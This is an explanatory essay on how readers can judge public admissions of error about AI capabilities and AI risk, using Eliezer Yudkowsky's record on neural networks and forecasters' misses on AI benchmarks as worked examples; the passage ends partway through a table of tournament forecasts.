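# Public admissions of error about AI capabilities and AI risk

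## What counts as admitting an error in public

An admission of error is a public statement by a person or organisation that something it earlier said, forecast or did was wrong. People who comment on artificial intelligence (AI) make such statements fairly often. Researchers withdraw essays, forecasters review their misses, nonprofits keep public lists of their mistakes, companies explain why a product went wrong, and people who bet on the pace of progress sometimes have to pay. A reader new to the subject may take these statements as evidence about whom to trust. How good that evidence is depends on exactly what the source (the person or organisation whose reliability the reader is judging) has admitted.

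### What the experts disagree about

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers run the program on examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve, so nobody writes the program's rules by hand. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, and it has dominated the field since the early 2010s. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a deep neural network that learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing and is then trained further to follow instructions. Some well-known arguments about the dangers of AI date from before deep learning became dominant, so readers often have to ask whether they still apply.

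Researchers track progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI systems. Benchmark scores are easy to compare from year to year but hard to translate into anything a layperson cares about. Time horizons are meant to be easier to understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

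The larger disputes concern systems that do not exist yet, or that exist only on some definitions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary, so two experts who give different dates for it may mean different things. An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when a stated level of AI will arrive. People often quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance it will have arrived. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Some writers think advanced AI will probably cause such a catastrophe, and others think the worry is confused.

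Even close colleagues can disagree widely on these questions. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, two researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, give median dates for when the US economy will grow by more than 5% a year, presumably because AGI has come into wide use. Ege Erdil's median falls between 2055 and 2060, and Matthew Barnett's between 2035 and 2040. Erdil puts weight on AI's slow progress at common sense, physical tasks and acting on its own. Both could look at the same data, so a newcomer is unlikely to resolve the disagreement by reading them more carefully.

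Many readers defer to particular people on AI risk. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) explained why he had publicly raised doubts about Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on existential risk from AI. Yudkowsky's post "Death with Dignity" had conveyed that humanity was virtually certain to die soon. Garfinkel thought this view was wrong and potentially damaging. He also thought that the post contained little real argument, and that it had an impact because readers habitually gave weight to Yudkowsky's opinions. If he was right about that habit, the reliability of a few individuals matters a good deal, and readers need some way to judge it from outside.

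### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard form. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who faces two putative experts with conflicting claims and who cannot use opinions of his own about the subject to choose between them. He lists five kinds of evidence that such a novice might still have:

- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
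- agreement from other putative experts on one side or the other;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' past track records.

Goldman does not discuss admissions of error, so where they fit in his list has to be inferred. They bear most directly on track records, which he thinks may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can judge some of an expert's past claims even if they cannot judge her present ones, because a claim can be out of a layperson's reach at one time and within it later. Few people in 2000 could say whether a solar eclipse would be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will know. A novice can therefore wait to see what happens and credit the person who predicted it correctly.

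Some claims about AI work the same way. "A model will score above 80% on this exam by 2025" is a technical judgement when someone makes it and a matter of public record afterwards. Unfortunately, the claims that matter most can't be checked like this. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction. A newcomer assembling a track record will therefore find mostly smaller, nearer-term predictions, and has to judge how much they reveal about the larger one.

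Goldman also concedes that novices will only occasionally be able to find out an expert's track record. An admission helps because the source has done some of the searching and identified a particular claim that failed. But the source also chose which failure to admit, so a reader who sees ten admitted errors can't tell whether the source made ten in total or a hundred.

Admissions of error fit less easily with two other items in the list. Goldman suggests that a novice watching a debate can notice when one expert always answers her rival's points and the rival never answers hers. He treats this as an inconclusive sign of superior expertise. By that measure, an expert who says "you are right, I was wrong about that" does worse than a stubborn opponent with a ready reply. The other item is the experts' interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, which found that 38%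 of nonprofit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of company-funded ones. If money can influence findings that much, it can presumably influence admissions too. An admission that loses a source customers or standing is more telling than one that supports its next product or fundraising appeal.

### Anderson's tests of honesty and responsibility

Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, is more optimistic about what lay people can do in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whether a scientist deserves trust by assessing the scientist's expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility. Expertise is a matter of training, publications and standing in the field. Honesty means communicating what one believes without misleading by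 selection. Conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data, a past record of faked results, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents all count against a scientist's honesty. Epistemic responsibility means answering to other competent inquirers when they raise evidence or arguments against one's claims.

Admissions of error belong mainly under responsibility. One failing Anderson lists there is "dialogic irrationality", which means repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. A layperson can spot this from the form of the exchange, without knowing who is right. Suppose a critic of evolution asserts that there are no transitional fossils, a palaeontologist describes a series of them leading to modern whales, and the critic repeats the assertion without attempting a reply. By contrast, a source that admits an error has at least registered an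 objection and changed something in response.

Anderson's main example is the dispute over the "hockey stick", a reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years that showed a steep recent rise. Critics attacked it in 2003. The US National Academy of Sciences investigated, found errors, and confirmed the substance of the result. One of the original researchers corrected the errors and published new work using better data, which again showed the rise. Despite this, opponents kept alleging fraud in the 1998 paper, and Anderson says such claims "live on forever".

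The researchers in that story admitted errors and kept their conclusion, and they were right to keep it. An admission is therefore not suspect merely because it leaves the source's main view unchanged. This one was credible because outsiders had examined the same errors and published their own judgment of whether the conclusion held.

Anderson's tests apply only partly to AI. She counts it against scientists if they avoid peer review or go to the press before making their case to experts. Much of the argument about AI risk appears on blogs, forums and company websites, so applying her rule strictly would disqualify people on every side. She also advises lay people to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. There is no such consensus on when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, and people who have to vote, choose a career or give money may not be able to wait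 for one.

Neil Levy (2024) raises a more basic objection in *No Trespassing!*. He accepts that criteria like Goldman's are useful guides, but denies that novices can apply them in enough depth to escape doubt about whom to believe, because doing so takes expertise they lack. This objection affects some judgments about admissions of error more than others. Anyone can check that an admission exists, when the source made it and what it covers. Deciding whether the error undermines the rest of the source's case is much harder, and amateurs who feel sure of the answer should probably distrust that feeling.

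### What an admission is, and the forms it takes

Several things that resemble an admission of error fall outside the definition. Quietly editing a web page is not an admission, because nobody has stated anything. Nor is an accusation by a critic, however well founded. "I don't know" admits ignorance rather than error, and has its own literature. Skipper argues in *The Humility Heuristic* that people who admit to not knowing one thing deserve at least slightly more trust when they assert another, because the admission suggests a general aversion to saying false things. He makes an exception for forced admissions. A pupil who cannot translate a French sentence in front of the class has to say so, and this shows nothing about his honesty elsewhere. The reasoning plausibly extends to errors, in which case a company that confirms a fault after journalists have documented it also shows nothing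 about its honesty elsewhere.

The hardest borderline case is when people say they have "updated", which people in this field often do, meaning that they have changed their estimate. The old estimate may have been reasonable until new evidence arrived, or they may have misread evidence that was already available. Only someone who says they misread the evidence has admitted an error, and many announcements don't make clear which happened.

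Public admissions come in five main forms.

- In a retraction, a source withdraws a claim or a whole text. In 2022 a forum writer put the chance at more than 30% that AI systems would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years, and later retracted the post.
- A correction replaces a particular mistake and leaves the rest of the work in place, as when the climate researcher in Anderson's example fixed the errors in the temperature record.
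- A mistakes page is a standing public list of a source's own errors, to which the source adds over time. GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, keeps one.
- A retrospective is a dated text in which a source compares its past claims or plans with what happened. Barnett (2022), in *Updating my AI timelines*, is a short and borderline specimen: he describes how his views had moved towards earlier dates within months of his offering bets against people who already held them.
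- Someone who concedes a bet accepts that an agreed test has gone, or will go, against him. The offer in question came from Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*; Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu on 23 December.

The forms of admission differ in how much control they give people over which claims are judged and how. Someone writing a retrospective chooses the claims and the standard for judging them long after the event, and someone who keeps a mistakes page decides what goes on it. A bettor has the least control because an opponent agreed to the terms beforehand, though those terms may poorly reflect the real disagreement.

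The retraction and the bet in this list belong to the same argument. Barnett and Besiroglu offered the bet in reply to the forum post, which they thought was strongly overstated. The post's author then withdrew it, and both bettors later conceded. Counting these admissions would show errors on both sides, but not who had been closer to the truth. The lost bet does not show that the post was right, because the bet was about particular milestones and the post was about danger.

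### False statements, missed forecasts and bad decisions

"We were wrong" can refer to at least three different things, and sources do not always make clear which.

A false statement is a claim about how things are or were that does not match the facts at the time. A careful person can make one honestly.

A forecast is not necessarily wrong because it gave a low probability to something that then happened. If a forecaster gives each of fifty independent events a 10% chance and her probabilities are good, about five of them should occur, and she has no reason to apologise for each one. A single such event is only weak evidence that her probabilities are bad, but an event she put at 0.1%, or a run of events she put at 10%, is much stronger evidence. People who write "this will never work" without giving a number have in effect given a probability close to zero, and readers can hold them to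 that.

A decision was good if it was sensible given the alternatives and what the person knew or could easily have found out, even if it turned out badly. A gambler who takes a terrible bet and wins has still made a mistake, but nobody is likely to ask for an explanation. Public admissions therefore probably over-represent choices that ended badly and leave out many poor choices that ended well.

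All three can occur in one episode. Suppose a company's chief scientist says in March that its model cannot write working attack code, when it already can. In the same interview, she puts the chance of a serious attack using the model within a year at 5%. The company releases the model without extra safeguards, and an attack follows in June. If the company then announces that it "got cyber risk wrong", it may be admitting that the claim about what the model could do was false, a serious error that better testing would have prevented. It may mean the 5% estimate, which might have been fair. Or it may mean the decision to release the model, which could have been reckless even at 5%. The announcement should affect a reader's trust differently in each case.

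### The order of the work

Weighing an admission takes five steps, and each uses the result of the one before.

1. Recover the original claim, in the source's own words and with its date. People misremember what they predicted, and critics misremember it too.
2. Judge the claim: decide whether it was an error at all, and if so whether it was a false statement, a poor forecast or a bad decision.
3. Compare the old version with the new one. A source may have changed its estimate, or only the definition of the thing it was estimating.
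4. Test the concession against the source's main conclusion. It is load-bearing if the main conclusion depended on the claim, and cosmetic if it reads as though the source had given something up while its conclusion, confidence and conduct stay as they were.
5. Adjust trust, up or down, according to how much more likely a reliable source would be to make this admission than an unreliable one.

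## Establishing what early AI risk theorists claimed about neural networks

Most readers see an admission of error before they see the original claim, so they have to find out what the person said, when, and how confidently. This is harder than it sounds, because accounts of old claims tend to come from people who already admire or dislike whoever made them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's views on neural networks are a good case to practise on. He has been writing in public since the 1990s, and much of that writing survives. He has also admitted a mistake, and his readers still argue about what it was.

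### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2008

Critics sometimes quote Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post "Logical or Connectionist AI?". "Connectionist" is an older word for AI built from neural networks. The "logical" alternative, also called symbolic AI or "good old-fashioned AI", uses programs that reason with facts and rules written by people. In the post, Yudkowsky complained that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for thirty years. Quoted alone, that complaint sounds like a prediction that they would keep failing.

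The surrounding sentences make that reading hard to defend. Yudkowsky explained "failing" as "not yet succeeding" and added that he didn't think this alone supported any particular conclusion. He was annoyed that people still presented neural networks as a revolutionary new idea, and he attributed this to a successful marketing campaign decades earlier. His statement about the past was true, and he made no forecast in the passage.

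He did forecast that the rival approach, old-fashioned symbolic systems, would not yield general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of ...". Someone who knows only that he was rude about neural networks in 2008 might assume that he backed symbolic systems, and at least one later critic believed he had.

It is harder to establish what Yudkowsky expected to work. One reader of his posts from those years found a recurring theme that AGI would have to come from a design its builders understood, such as a detailed imitation of the brain. Yudkowsky wrote warmly about one robotics project that used neural networks, apparently because the researchers had copied biology carefully and knew in detail how the result worked. Nobody understands today's large language models in that way. If this reader is right, Yudkowsky's view in 2008 does conflict with what happened later. But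 the reader inferred that view from several posts, so it deserves less confidence than a direct quotation.

A 2010 discussion adds to the uncertainty. Yudkowsky had a chance to say that the machine learning of the time could not produce AGI even with a smarter approach, but he seems to have held back. He said only that most projects calling themselves AGI failed immediately. He thought this was largely a selection effect, since a sensible academic with a good partial solution would call it AI rather than AGI to avoid damaging their reputation.

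### What he admitted in 2023

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that year, Yudkowsky recalled that he used to say stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to AGI. (The transformer is a neural network design from 2017, and most large language models use it.) "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us", he said, adding that when that happens, you want to notice it and say "oops". Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, and Yudkowsky said yes.

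This is plainly an admission of error, but a narrow one. Yudkowsky was describing two beliefs, that adding layers to transformers would never produce AGI and that the method would stop yielding progress somewhere short of GPT-4. The release of GPT-4 refuted the second belief but left the first open, since few people would call GPT-4 an AGI. He seems to have become less sure of the first. In a TED talk the same year, he made what he called a wild guess that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers", and "zero" would mean that existing methods are enough.

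The claim Yudkowsky withdrew in his 2023 "oops" must date from 2017 or later, because transformers did not exist before then. He therefore cannot have been retracting anything in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" from 2008, and the quotation from that essay concerns a different matter. His phrase "I went around saying" suggests he made the withdrawn claim in conversation as much as in writing.

He deserves some credit for volunteering the error, but without the original statement, a reader can't tell how far short of GPT-4 he had expected progress to stop or how confident he had been.

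### Two readings of the mistake

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks Yudkowsky was wrong only about timing. Gwern says Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work. Yudkowsky mainly objected that nobody could see what went on inside them, which would make them extremely hard to trust with great power, and Gwern thinks this is still true. Gwern says almost everyone, himself included, made the same mistake about timing. In 2008, even the most enthusiastic researchers had little more to show than wins in contests to recognise handwritten digits. He makes one exception for Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, but Gwern says he based this partly on projections of computing power and partly on discoveries in neuroscience that later systems hardly used.

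This account corrects the crudest criticisms, but parts of it are doubtful. The evidence in 2008 may have been better than Gwern remembers. Another participant in the discussion pointed to a 2007 Google lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, showed a network that learned from large amounts of unlabelled handwriting, and thought it was the first real leap in decades. "Only the timing" is also an odd summary of the Fridman interview, because Yudkowsky said there that he had been wrong about how far a method would go. He was still wrong even though nearly everyone else was too. The shared error shows that he did no worse than his peers on this question, which is a problem for readers who defer to him because they think he does better.

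Other critics have collected quotations to show that Yudkowsky expected neural networks not to work at all. When one critic asserted this in a post, another user asked which kind of neural network, since there have been several. This user said that in the interview Yudkowsky doubted only whether deep learning would get from its early successes to something much greater. The critic added a quotation to the post and defended the original wording because Yudkowsky himself had called his prediction wrong. But predicting that a method won't reach AGI is a much weaker claim than predicting that neural networks won't work, so admitting to the weaker prediction doesn't amount to admitting to the stronger one.

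The best-supported view is probably that Yudkowsky underrated deep learning for years, as most AI researchers did, and later said so. Clara Collier said roughly this in a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, and gave him credit for admitting the mistake. He does not seem to have published an explanation of when and why he changed his mind. People who looked for one could only guess. One guess was the 2016 victory of the Go program AlphaGo, based on a second-hand memory that it had surprised him. Without knowing why he made the mistake, readers can't tell whether he is still prone to it. His colleagues and critics disagree about whether the mistake weakens his argument that AI is dangerous.

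### A critic who checked his own memory

One of the people who searched for that explanation gave differing accounts of Yudkowsky's views in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for debating how to do the most good. The critic wrote that Yudkowsky was still rejecting deep learning in a Facebook group in the mid-to-late 2010s and thought symbolic AI more likely to succeed. The comments differ on the date and on what Yudkowsky said. One dated the exchange to 2015 or 2016, and another to about 2017. In one version, Yudkowsky said that deep learning was not "the royal road to AGI". In the other, he said that it would not lead to AGI.

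Another user replied that the part about symbolic AI was made up, and quoted the 2008 line about a computer the size of the moon. The critic stood by the recollection and suggested that Yudkowsky might have changed his mind after 2008. Someone else asked the critic to find the Facebook post, and said it would count against Yudkowsky's forecasting record if he had written it.

On 18 January 2026, the critic added a note to the old comments, telling readers to treat the recollections in them as unreliable. The critic had found the Facebook exchanges, which the note dates to between 2016 and 2018, and discovered that the recollections were wrong in important details. In one comment, the critic also struck out the sentences concerned but left them legible. This was a good way to make a correction, because anyone who finds the old claim also sees that it was withdrawn.

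There is no reason to think the critic was lying. People misremember exchanges from eight or ten years ago, probably more easily when the false version suits their argument. A careful reader could have been suspicious before January 2026, because the date and wording changed between tellings and a dated text was evidence against the story. Even a first-hand memory is weaker evidence than a dated text. Anyone who repeated the story before the correction should check it, since the person it came from no longer stands behind it.

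### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which Garfinkel dates to 2008, is a better source for his early picture of AGI. They disagreed about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive and how concentrated it would be. In passages Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky describes the scenario he tended to visualise as "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team working in a basement combines some deep insights of its own with published research and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI then improves itself very quickly, a process he called an intelligence explosion.

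Garfinkel picks out four considerations that Yudkowsky offered in support:

- a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte;
- the brain does not look very complicated next to a computer operating system;
- humans far outperform chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky attributed to a small improvement in the brain's architecture;
- natural selection is a simple process, and yet it produced the human mind.

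All four suggest that a small amount of good design can achieve a great deal. Hanson thought that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", now called data. Garfinkel finds Yudkowsky's reasons too weak for such an extreme conclusion. He thinks Hanson's side fits the following decade better, since progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

Claims from the debate can grow when other people retell them. For example, Garfinkel's main text says Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred billion billion) in little more than a week, once AI had developed the relevant nanotechnology. Garfinkel's footnote shows that Hanson had raised the figure, and that Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right", except perhaps for the tail end of the process. Yudkowsky suggested instead that it would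 take some years to bring the AI to a critical point, followed by an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology, and more after that. This is still an extreme forecast, as Garfinkel says, but repeating "twenty orders of magnitude in a week" as Yudkowsky's prediction would leave out his heavy qualification of that number.

Garfinkel warns readers that he was working from rough notes and had last read the 741-page book version of the debate some years earlier. He adds that some of Yudkowsky's views in the debate were more reasonable than Hanson's. For example, Hanson had praised CYC, a long-running project to give computers common sense by writing down a huge number of facts by hand, which Garfinkel now considers a clear dead end. So Hanson could be closer to the truth about the importance of computing power and data and still misjudge a particular project.

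### Garfinkel's six examples

The third of six items in Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky comes from the debate. Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked the items and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successful predictions. Because the items are cherry-picked, they can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong, but readers can look up the specific claims.

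Garfinkel regards the first two items as fairly clear-cut. The first comes from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty. In it, he guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought that people were virtually certain to misuse it, and that humanity would either create superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or wipe itself out. The technology didn't arrive by then, so the date was wrong and the claim about misuse was never tested. It would therefore overstate his error to say that he predicted extinction by 2010.

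The second item dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team's AI to "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. This is the clearest failed forecast on the list, since the whole range has passed. The other evidence Garfinkel gives for this item is much weaker. The team's institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was also developing a programming language called Flare. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could, but Garfinkel isn't sure that Yudkowsky wrote those words. Garfinkel also suspects that two technical papers have aged badly, but he admits that he had not properly read them, so readers can leave them out of the count.

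The fourth and fifth items concern arguments, so no one can settle them on a particular date. Garfinkel says Yudkowsky treated the case for AI risk as nearly decisive by the early 2010s, although it had large gaps. Many versions relied on an extremely sudden "take-off" in AI capabilities, including the one Nick Bostrom developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As evidence of Yudkowsky's confidence, Garfinkel cites a probability of doom "around the 50% range". But Yudkowsky recalled this figure later, so it may be inaccurate, like any recollection.

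The fifth item is about "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between gambles follow certain consistency rules, the agent acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a numerical score, its "utility". Yudkowsky made such an argument central to a 2016 introduction to AI risk. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that we can infer little from such arguments about how an AI would behave, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. Yudkowsky's argument is public and dated, but people disagree about what he meant it to prove.

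### Yudkowsky's essays on his own mistakes

The sixth charge is that, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had written about his early mistakes and had disavowed his work from before 2003. One commenter on the post objected that about half the examples were more than fifteen years old and came from a period Yudkowsky had explicitly disowned. The commenter compared using the 1999 essay to digging up someone's high-school views on communism. Garfinkel had anticipated this objection. He thought that twenty was not that young, and that the old belief closely resembled the current one because both gave a high probability to imminent doom from a new technology.

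In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about his mistakes between roughly 1996 and 2002. In one of them, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he describes realizing that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have killed everyone.

By his account, he had been thinking about intelligence by contrasting the human mind with natural selection. In 2002 a reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that his plans for AI looked a lot like his picture of human thought. He answered that engineers would find a completely alien mind too hard to build, a reply he later regarded as an excuse. Then he tried to write a science fiction story about a device that forced certain outcomes without thinking. The device gave him a third example, and he saw what all three had in common. He called it an optimisation process, meaning anything that narrows the future to a small range of possibilities. Such a process could steer towards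 any outcome, good or bad. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and wondered how he had missed this for six years.

This is a frank admission of a serious error, but it concerns the danger of AI. The essay does not mention the nanotechnology forecast, the expectation of success by 2010 or the programming language. Garfinkel had said that Yudkowsky's writing about his mistakes mainly explained why he took so long to become worried, which fairly describes this essay. Yudkowsky's blanket disavowal covers the 1999 and 2001 claims, but he doesn't say which of them were wrong or why. It can't cover the debate with Hanson, which came later. Garfinkel published his criticism in 2022, before Yudkowsky said "oops" to Fridman, so anyone who repeats it today should take that interview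 into account.

Yudkowsky also warns in the essay that people can avoid admitting an error by changing their beliefs gradually. He writes that his 2001 self gave a rival scenario more and more probability without ever saying "I was wrong before", and found a new justification for the same plan each time someone challenged his strategy. Each step in such a sequence can look like responsible updating, so a reader who wants to find the error has to compare the earliest statement with the latest, rather than each version only with the one before.

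He also cautioned that his memory was unreliable, and that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. People who had been present had already corrected him once, and he could not stand to reread his old writing. His account of his errors is a good guide to where to look, but his old texts are better evidence of what he believed at the time.

### The replies to Garfinkel, and his second thoughts

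Before publishing *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in it. He did, and he added a link near the top of the post to his reflections on what he thought it got right and wrong. There he narrowed his point about sudden take-offs. His main claim was now that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident of a sudden take-off, because the arguments had significant gaps. This criticizes Yudkowsky's reasoning at the time, so it would hold even if a sudden take-off eventually happened. Garfinkel also said he would add caveats to the item on coherence arguments or leave it out. Shah and another commenter had shown him a more favourable way to read Yudkowsky's use of those arguments, though he wasn't sure about that reading.

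Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to the whole approach in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided making big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still give his ideas a lot of weight. Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker doesn't necessarily have unusually reliable probabilities, and that he had questioned only the reliability of Yudkowsky's probabilities.

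Ngo used made-up numbers to argue that how much a funder defers to Yudkowsky might make little difference in practice. Suppose a project is worth funding only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims, which he thinks are 90% likely and everyone else thinks are 10% likely. A funder who treats him as one researcher among many will estimate about 10%. A funder who halves his figure to 45% for overconfidence, and gives the result 30% of the weight, gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely decides a grant in such an uncertain field.

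Shah thought the stakes were far higher. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction from pandemics matters only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't kill everyone first, compared with half of all cases if the likelihood is 50%. But the 99.99% was Shah's rough impression of Yudkowsky's view. Shah said he had no citation for another figure, about how much Yudkowsky thought his own work could reduce the risk, and was guessing. Ngo answered that he didn't think Yudkowsky had ever made a claim that big. Even specialists who know a person's work well will fill in numbers from memory, so it helps newcomers to check where each one comes from.

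### A procedure for recovering a claim

A newcomer can do most of this work with a search engine and some patience. The aim is to state the original claim in a way that the person who made it would accept.

1. **Exact words.** Find the sentence in the original text or recording. If only a paraphrase survives, say so, and don't put it in quotation marks.
2. **Date.** Note when the person said it and what existed at the time. For an essay revised over several years, find out which version you are reading. Check for later corrections, both to the claim and to any criticism of it.
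3. **Confidence.** Copy the probability if there is one. If not, copy the wording, because "my guess" and "virtual certainty" commit people to very different things. Don't turn the words into a number and then attribute the number to the person.
4. **Scope.** Write down what the claim was about and any conditions attached to it. Then check that a later admission covers the same thing.
5. **Context.** Read at least the paragraphs before and after. Look for whom the person was answering, whether a figure came from somebody else, and what informed people believed at the time.

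## Telling forecasters' errors from bad luck on AI benchmarks

Once a reader has the original claim in the source's own words, they can decide whether it was an error. This is hard when the claim was a probability, because an unlikely event can happen without the forecaster having been wrong. Benchmarks are useful for studying this problem because forecasters have made numerical forecasts about them for years, and many of the results are now known.

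### How to score a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts, so that those she puts at 10% happen about one time in ten. If three of her 10% events are independent, meaning that one happening makes the others no more likely, the chance of all three happening is one in a thousand. If results keep landing outside her range on both sides, her ranges are too narrow. If they nearly always land above her range, her forecasts are also too low.

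Forecasters use scoring rules to measure the accuracy of their predictions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Anyone can get 0.25 on every question by answering 50%.

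The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is again better. In the same example, she scores 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry, which she had given a 20% chance.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.96 and just under 1, which are nearly the same. Their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 6.9, and someone who had said 0% would get an infinitely bad score. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful for judging people who said something was practically impossible.

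Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen her expected score.

Neither score means much on its own, because a person who forecasts only easy questions will score well. Comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same questions.

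### Steinhardt's contest

The first well-documented forecasting miss on AI benchmarks comes from a contest that the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group set up in August 2021. They asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The two that became well known are MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool them.

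The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on video and somewhat slower on the altered images.

Luck played a part in the MATH result. The record of 50.3% was published on the day the question closed, which Steinhardt had heard was a coincidence. Steinhardt (2023) says in his follow-up a year later, *AI forecasting two years in*, that this one system raised the best score from 7% to 50%. On those figures, if its developers had published a day later, the contest would have recorded about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

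But a single day can't explain all of the forecasting error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given only about a 25% chance that the score would be higher in 2026.

Some forecasters may also have looked more confident than they were because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, who had published his own forecasts for the contest, wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's post that he thought there was a 40% chance this limit explained his miss on MMLU. On MATH, he thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit, and he called his prediction "quite poor". His admission is useful because he considered the limit's effect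 on each question separately and accepted it as an excuse only where it might apply.

Steinhardt had made no numerical forecast for 2022, but he had written at the time that he was surprised that the crowd predicted more than 50% on MATH by 2025. He concluded that he would have done worse than the crowd. He then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle of his range.

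In the follow-up, Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed in advance the improvements he expected to raise the MATH score, and most of them happened, but he had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data. Few forecasters check their successes like this, though an accurate forecast based on bad reasoning is also lucky. He pointed out that his evidence came from only two questions.

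### The 2022 tournament

A much larger test began while Steinhardt was writing his first review. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute published its review in September 2025.

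The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
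| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

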